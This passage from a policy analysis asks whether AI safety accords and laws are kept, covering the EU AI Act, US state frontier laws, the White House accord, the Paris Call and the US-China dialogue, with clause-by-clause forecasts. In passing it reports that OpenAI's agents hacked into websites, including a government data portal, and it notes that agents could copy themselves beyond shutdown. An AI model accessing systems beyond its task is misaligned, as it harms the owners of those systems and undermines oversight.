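Supporters of the view can reply that limits are already arriving through law rather than accords. The EU's AI Act is the main example. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a company to withdraw a model (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

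Most developers only have to do paperwork, which means keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data. But those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This requirement limits conduct, since a developer could break the law by releasing a dangerous model even if it is well documented.

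The limit is not numerical. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, they proceed with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. This is close to the Seoul promise, except that a regulator oversees it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. It refers to xAI as X, the name of its sister company. Meta must still obey the Act, even though it did not sign the code.

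So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Some concerned security and outside evaluation at leading developers. Others went to more than 30 companies that had published no training-data summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were less simple than the title suggests.

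In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the Commission to proceed to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and withdrawals.

The accords had no part in starting the Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley. But there is good evidence that the code, which sets out the Act's working rules, drew on an accord's text. Velasco and colleagues say that the code's drafters built on the commitments from earlier summits, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups while leading the scientific report. Still, the drafters might have written something similar from Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing policies.

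### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 was the first U.S. law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Large developers must publish a framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also follow the framework they publish, so a company that wrote "we will pause" and then didn't could face a penalty. That risk gives companies' lawyers a reason to weaken their commitments by replacing "will" with "may".

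State senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier California bill that went further, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after industry objections, and SB 53 contains neither rule. Wiener expects audits to return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

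New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits of whether a company follows its framework. This is a stronger check than publication, but the company still writes the framework it is audited against.

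| Law | Limit on conduct | Mostly documents? | Link to the accords |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most advanced models must address severe risks, and the Commission can order a withdrawal | Yes for most developers, less so for the most advanced | Good evidence for the code of practice, none for the Act itself |
| California SB 53 | Companies must follow their own frameworks | Yes | Plausible but indirect |
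| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California, after amendment | Yes | Plausible but indirect |
| Illinois SB 315 | No fixed limit on models, but outside audits | Yes | None shown |

The state laws therefore repeat the pattern in the accords. Legislators kept the documentation requirements, but in California and New York they dropped the only clause that could have blocked a release outright. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models, specifically on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

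How much Seoul contributed to SB 53 is uncertain. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the law an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce, and California's legislators wrote in it that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. Seoul probably helped establish that practice, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework before the summit and the other nine companies did so afterwards. But SB 1047 already called for written safety protocols three months before Seoul, and METR had proposed such policies in 2023, so the summit and California's legislators may simply have taken up the same idea. The personal link through Bengio is also weak, since he was one of many reviewers of a draft of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report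 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which led to the law.

These laws don't follow the order the institutions-first view predicts. Britain built the best-funded testing institute but has no frontier law. The EU created its AI Office while it was finishing the Act, largely to enforce it, and California legislated without a testing body.

Laws survive elections better than executive orders. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A year later SB 53 is still in force, and the federal bill closest to passing may protect it. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, wants stricter state laws to stand and weaker ones to be overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may still have had some effect. *Where State AI Legislation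 Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different bargain, which OpenAI proposed in 2026. Congress would copy the three states' laws, strengthen the American testing centre and then override the states. If Congress wrote the centre into law and gave it the power to hold back models, that would be the clearest case so far of an institution from the accords coming to constrain developers. None of the current proposals seems to give it that power. The House draft of June 2026 would require audits every six months, but that requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

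### When the limits would be overdue

Without a deadline, people can use the institutions-first view to excuse any delay. The ozone and climate negotiations suggest rough deadlines. If AI negotiations had moved as fast after Bletchley as the ozone negotiations did, governments would have agreed binding limits by May 2026. The slower pace of the climate negotiations would give them until the middle of 2029.

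The Geneva summit of 21–22 June 2027 is a fairer date for judging the case that institutions come first. By then the British and American institutes will have been testing unreleased models for almost three years, and the Commission will have had its power to fine for nearly eleven months. If governments leave Geneva without having published a draft of even one shared threshold, it will be hard to blame a lack of evidence or institutions. The Swiss plans don't mention a shared threshold. The government has budgeted about CHF6 million and chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. It also hopes to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", as reported in NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, which would be another deliverable rather than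 a constraint on behavior.

The view that institutions come first could be tested sooner if a developer reported that a model had crossed the developer's own risk threshold without adequate safeguards, and sold it in Europe anyway. The Commission would have the evidence, staff and legal power to stop the sale. If it only asked for more documents, that would count against the view, because the limits would have failed even though the institutions were already in place.

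## Cases that tell the explanations apart

Each of the five explanations fits part of the record, so the most useful promises are those on which they disagree. There are four kinds:

- A public promise that somebody powerful would rather not keep. If missing checks are the problem, signatories should keep it, since everyone would notice a failure. If they keep only what is cheap, they should drop it whenever keeping it would lead to something expensive.
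- A cheap promise that outsiders can't observe. The low cost should lead signatories to keep it, while the lack of checks should lead them to neglect it.
- An expensive promise that rivals have made too. Race pressure should mostly disappear once everyone shares the restraint. If expense alone is the problem, it makes little difference what rivals have promised.
- A promise whose author has left office. Only the change-of-government explanation gives a strong reason to expect it to do worse than others.

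The institutions-first view mainly predicts that limits will arrive some time after the bodies that can measure and police them.

### Five cases with known results

The table applies the explanations to five cases. No accord required the 2026 pauses, but each explanation still implies something about whether a company would hold back voluntarily.

| Case | Cheap promises | Race pressure | Nobody could check | Change of government | Institutions first | What happened |
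|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for shared risk thresholds | Lapse, if officials expected limits to follow | Kept, since a draft gives rivals no advantage | Kept, since anyone could see a failure | Lapse | Late | Lapsed |
| Security of model weights | Cheap measures only | Kept where theft would help a rival | Neglected | No effect | Slow improvement | Unknown, since few companies published evidence |
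| Pre-deployment access | Kept while tests don't delay releases | Refused when a launch is urgent | Kept, since testers know what they received | Weaker in the US from January 2025 | Grows with the institutes | Little in early 2024, then regular; the UK's was interrupted in September 2026 |
| Twenty safety frameworks | Kept | Kept | Kept | No effect | Kept | Twelve published |
| Pauses in 2026 | None, or only painless ones | None unless rivals pause too | None, since nobody could confirm them | None while the administration opposes restraint | None before shared limits exist | OpenAI and Anthropic both paused |

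Race pressure and missing checks explain the thresholds case poorly. The change-of-government explanation fits the result, though perhaps partly by luck, since the plan had stalled before Biden left office. The easy-promise explanation fits only if officials anticipated the limits that a draft might lead to, and nobody has shown that they did.

The evidence on access best fits the institutions-first view and the explanation that developers keep promises that are easy to keep. Access grew as the institutes hired staff, and there is little sign that testing delayed releases. The change-of-government explanation fits worst, since Trump's officials signed agreements with more developers than Biden's had. Missing checks can't explain the early refusals either, because the UK institute knew exactly which models it had not received, and Politico's report later made this public.

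Every prediction the explanations make about the safety frameworks is wrong, which suggests a cause that none of them includes. The most likely one is still that nobody was responsible for collecting the frameworks. If so, among equally demanding promises, those with someone named to collect what was promised should be kept more often.

The promise to secure model weights should have been the best test of whether companies keep easy promises even when nobody checks, but outsiders can't judge how well companies kept it. The same will be true of any easy promise whose fulfillment outsiders can't observe. The evidence has to come out later, through a theft, a lawsuit or a former employee. An embedded evaluator could also compare a company's security with what it promised in 2023, if the company agreed to make that part of the evaluation.

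The pauses went against all five explanations. Race pressure can still account for them if one adds that the Hugging Face breach had made racing more dangerous and that both companies were far enough ahead to slow down. This may be true, but race pressure deserves less credit for explaining the pauses if it needs these additions after the fact.

That problem affects the whole table, because whoever fills it in already knows the last column. "Late" is an especially safe prediction, since nobody can show it is wrong until someone names a date. Promises whose results are not yet known are a fairer test, and governments and companies made several in the autumn of 2026.

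### The White House accord and its dates

Trump signed the 29 September accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of the four layers of controls that the companies agreed to. The companies would monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Most of these pledges are for deliverables, because a company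 can fulfill them by creating a team, signing a contract and appointing a committee.

The first layer also contains a severe constraint pledge, under which companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Few pledges in any of the accords are so easy to break, since one incident is enough. This was already a problem for at least one signatory, OpenAI, which had acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

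The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, and set some dates (CNA 2026, citing a White House statement).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls |
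| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

All five deadlines are for deliverables. In September the companies promised to ensure that their models don't hack anything, but the December deadline is only for announcing a process for the controls that should prevent it. A company could meet every deadline in the table while its agents were breaking into servers. Some of the wording also became softer, from "robust" controls in September to "minimum" standards in December, and companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January.

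A charitable explanation is that these are first steps. A company has to hire an auditor before the auditor can find anything, and a new task force would naturally begin with what it can count.

The accord also requires much more change from some companies than from others. OpenAI has had a safety committee on its board since 2024, and Anthropic had a METR team working inside the company before the December meeting, so the dated promises add little new for either. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, may have to build most of the four layers from scratch.

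Unlike the Seoul company commitments, the accord now has officials who call the signatories in and give them deadlines. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its report is therefore due on 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline. Governments have kept every promise of this kind that has come due, so a missing report would be surprising.

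The accord is also the closest thing so far to a test of shared restraint among rivals, because six competitors made the same promises on the same day. The test is imperfect because no Chinese developer signed, and the promises cover a company's controls but not when it may release a model.

The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean that the January standards will be one common minimum or six separate ones. A common minimum would be close to a shared limit, while six separate standards would repeat Seoul, where each company chose its own thresholds. The companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly to establish standards. But Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer six separate standards.

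In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to a self-regulation standard but thought it left other questions open. The signatories themselves wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law as the technology develops.

### A forecast for each clause

Each probability in the next table is an illustrative guess at the chance that all six companies will have done what the clause requires by the end of June 2027, even if they do it late.

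The allowance for lateness matters because all six companies eventually kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but only four met the deadline. If each company independently had a two-in-three chance of meeting a deadline, all six would meet it about 9% of the time. That estimate is probably too low for the White House accord, because the task force is following up with the companies.

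| Clause | Class | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team formed | Deliverable | 95% |
| Control process announced | Deliverable | 90% |
| Board committee has met | Deliverable | 85% |
| Minimum internal standards in place | Deliverable, but hard for outsiders to see | 80% |
| External auditor hired | Deliverable | 75% |
| Companies fix the problems that auditors find | Constraint | 40% |
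| No model hacks or enters outside systems in unintended ways | Constraint | 15% |

The auditors get only a 75% chance, even though hiring one is simple, because all six companies would have to do it. If each is 95% likely to, the chance that all six will is roughly 0.95^6, or 74%. The chance for the internal team is higher because most of the companies already have a team that could do the job.

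The 40% is for a promise that could delay a product and that might be broken without the public ever hearing about it. The last figure is low because a single incident at any of the six companies would break the promise. Even if each company had a 73% chance of reaching the end of June without an incident, the chance that all six would do so is only about 15%.

These numbers give three quite different answers to the question of whether the companies will keep the accord. If "kept" means that they fulfil every clause, and the clauses are independent, the chance is

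0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.15 ≈ 0.026, or about 3%

If only the five dated clauses count, the chance is about 44%. The expected number of clauses the companies will keep is 4.8 out of seven, or 69%. Someone praising the accord could quote the 69% and a critic could quote the 3%, though both figures come from the same guesses.

The clauses aren't independent, since a company that takes its auditor seriously will probably take its board committee seriously too. The chance that the companies fulfil all seven clauses can't be higher than 15%, the chance of the least likely one. The chance that they fulfil all five dated clauses could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on how strongly those clauses are correlated.

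Grading the whole accord would be even less informative, so it's better to grade each clause separately. Under the four grades, the accord would be "partly kept" unless the companies fulfilled everything or nothing, so with these numbers it would get that grade about 97% of the time. The grade would cover both a year in which six companies hired auditors, obeyed them and had one minor incident, and a year in which they formed committees and ignored them.

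Timing could also mislead people. By early February 2027, all five dated clauses will have come due, and journalists will be able to count teams, auditors and meetings. They will know much less about whether the companies act on what their auditors tell them, because the auditors will have barely started. The accord will therefore probably look better in February than in June.

### The Paris Call

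Unlike the White House accord, the Paris Call still has no dates. Its list of signatories is also disputed, and that dispute has to be settled before anyone can grade the Call.

Six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and nine companies appear on both the Canadian and the Dutch lists, so they clearly signed. It is unclear whether Japan, Sierra Leone, the UK and Sakana AI did. Only the Dutch government lists the three countries, and it leaves out Sakana AI, which Stanciuc includes.

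Late endorsement plausibly explains some of the extra governments, but less so Japan. Global News named Japan among the initial endorsers, and the Dutch page gives 9 November as the signing date for all nine governments. The Dutch list also adds Japan and drops a Japanese company, so someone compiling the lists may have confused the two, though this is a guess. The most likely total is nine governments and ten companies, with some doubt about Sakana AI.

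The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a "publicly accessible shared repository" for them. The British signature matters most in practice, because the UK has the best-funded testing institute of any signatory and the repository would have much less in it without British test results.

The repository is a good test of whether promises need someone to make sure they are kept. It is cheap to build, everyone could see it, and it gives rivals little advantage, so most of the explanations imply that it will appear. But the signatories gave nobody the job of building it. They only recognised that the international network of institutes, which would be a natural host, can play a role in making results comparable. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raised a similar worry about the whole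 declaration, telling Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators and people to follow up.

Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. This may require little of France, Finland and the Netherlands, since the European Commission already runs such a channel for the AI Act, but Canada and Bahrain would have more to do.

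The developers made two promises that look more like constraints. The first, which is loosely worded, is to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". The second is to build fail-safes that can shut down any model "within their control", even one still in training or used only by their own staff.

The shutdown promise requires a developer to have a way of shutting a model down, but doesn't require using it at any particular level of risk, because the signatories set no shared limits. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model that somebody else runs. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of many of their models, so they couldn't shut down those copies.

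Still, it is useful as another example of a promise that takes little effort to keep and that outsiders can't observe. Any company can turn off its own servers, but it's harder to stop a thousand agents quickly or to be sure that none has copied itself elsewhere. Only a drill would show whether a company can do it. If an evaluator reports on such a drill, the report will give some evidence of whether companies keep promises they could break without outsiders noticing.

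OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, while Google and Meta signed only the White House accord. Comparing the two pairs in mid-2027 would not isolate the effect of the Paris Call, because OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let in embedded evaluators two months before Paris and would probably look more open anyway. A fair comparison would measure how much each company changes after 9 November.

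Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the Paris Call meeting, can't stand for a third consecutive term and leaves office in May 2027. His successor will inherit a declaration that is associated with Macron and has no deadline or secretariat. The repository is more likely to survive the change of president if it is already running by then.

### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

In their September agreement, Trump and Xi made two deliverable pledges: another round of talks on AI and a channel for incidents. The talks had already begun on a small scale. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* counts these discussions as the first round and says that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent led them.

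The two governments worded the deadline for the next exchange slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text as saying "by November 2026" and the Chinese text as saying "in November 2026". UDN reports more loosely that the two sides agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter. A December session would have met only the fourth-quarter deadline.

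UDN also reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, but it is unclear whether that session took place. AI came up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and a generous grader could count that as the November exchange. The stricter reading seems better, because the governments had promised a round of a dialogue, and two presidents touching on AI at a summit isn't quite that. The pledge should stay ungraded until one of the governments says whether the officials met.

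The channel has no deadline, and in November it was still being set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were establishing it. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* described the channel as one of the aims of the talks in Shenzhen.

In September, it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Seven weeks later, AFP was still reporting the same questions. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

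Some people have compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was working on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June. At that speed, the AI channel would have been ready in the first week of December 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since the technical details were already settled when the 1963 agreement was signed, but it shows that a few months is enough if both sides want the line.

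Setting up a channel is also much easier than using it well. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart, even though the two countries already had ways of talking.

The promise to warn each other promptly about serious incidents is therefore the real constraint. It requires a government to reveal something embarrassing, perhaps about one of its own companies, to its main rival. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, gives the example of AI agents that get into sensitive infrastructure in the other country. He writes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A warning in such a case would be strong evidence that states can keep a promise to a rival even when doing so hurts them.

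Outsiders may not learn of it, though, because both governments would have reasons to keep quiet. By mid-2027, outsiders will probably see at most an announcement that the channel works, or a test message.

The choice of officials could also affect the result. According to UDN, the two sides prepared the next round within their trade consultations, which gives the dialogue people who meet regularly and know each other. Most promises from the AI summits have lacked this. But if the trade talks break down over something unrelated to AI, the AI talks may stop too. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that anything like an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

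### A spoken understanding on military AI

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human control of military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him giving two versions of the promise. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

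A drone that picks its own target would break the promise under the first version, but might not under the second as long as a person had ordered the operation.

According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control". The quoted words are consistent with Bessent's account but don't confirm it, because they don't mention the military.

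The leaders had a chance to write it down the same day, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint text (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Its four points cover UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, but not AI. Russia may have objected to including AI, or nobody may have proposed it. In Lima in 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over nuclear weapons.

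The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI gets no grade because nobody signed anything, so it isn't an accord in the sense used here. It would be very hard to grade anyway, because neither government has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The word "involved" is the weakest part, because it covers an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds and so has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

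The understanding could still test the cheap-promise explanation. Both countries probably want to keep humans in charge of major attacks, so the explanation predicts that they would readily sign a text saying so. If they refuse, they may be worried about being held to the words later, which would suggest that written promises constrain states more than the explanation allows.

### What to look for by mid-2027

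By the end of June 2027, the White House deadlines will have passed, Macron will have left office and the Geneva summit will be over. The table lists results that would favour one explanation over the others, and the main reason to be careful about each result.

| Result | Explanation it would favour | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| All six companies meet the dated clauses, but some ignore their auditors' serious findings | Cheap promises | Outsiders may not hear about the findings |
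| All six accept delays that the new controls cause, or one drops a control because a developer outside the accord has released a rival model | Race pressure | Rivals are a convenient excuse |
| Companies whose evaluators can publish freely fix more problems than the others | Nobody could check | Careful companies may choose stricter evaluators |
| Work on the Paris repository stops after Macron leaves | Change of government | It may have stopped before he left |
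| The six companies adopt one common minimum standard, or governments publish a draft threshold at Geneva | Institutions first | The standard might be set so low that it changes nothing |
| The White House milestones are complete and the Paris repository is still empty | Someone has to collect on a promise | Trump also has more influence over these companies than Macron does |

Nvidia is a smaller test of what happens when the person who made a promise leaves. Huang resigned as its chief executive in November, less than two months after signing the accord, and the company still sent somebody to the December meeting. If Nvidia alone misses the deadlines, his departure may be part of the reason, but Nvidia also had the most to build, and that may have contributed too.

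The most likely result is that the companies meet most of the dated clauses and outsiders know little about the rest. This would fit the cheap-promise explanation and the institutions-first view equally well, because both predict that teams, auditors and committees come first. Their predictions differ only when an auditor finds something that should delay an important release. The cheap-promise explanation predicts that the company will release the model on time, while the institutions-first view predicts it will at least sometimes wait.
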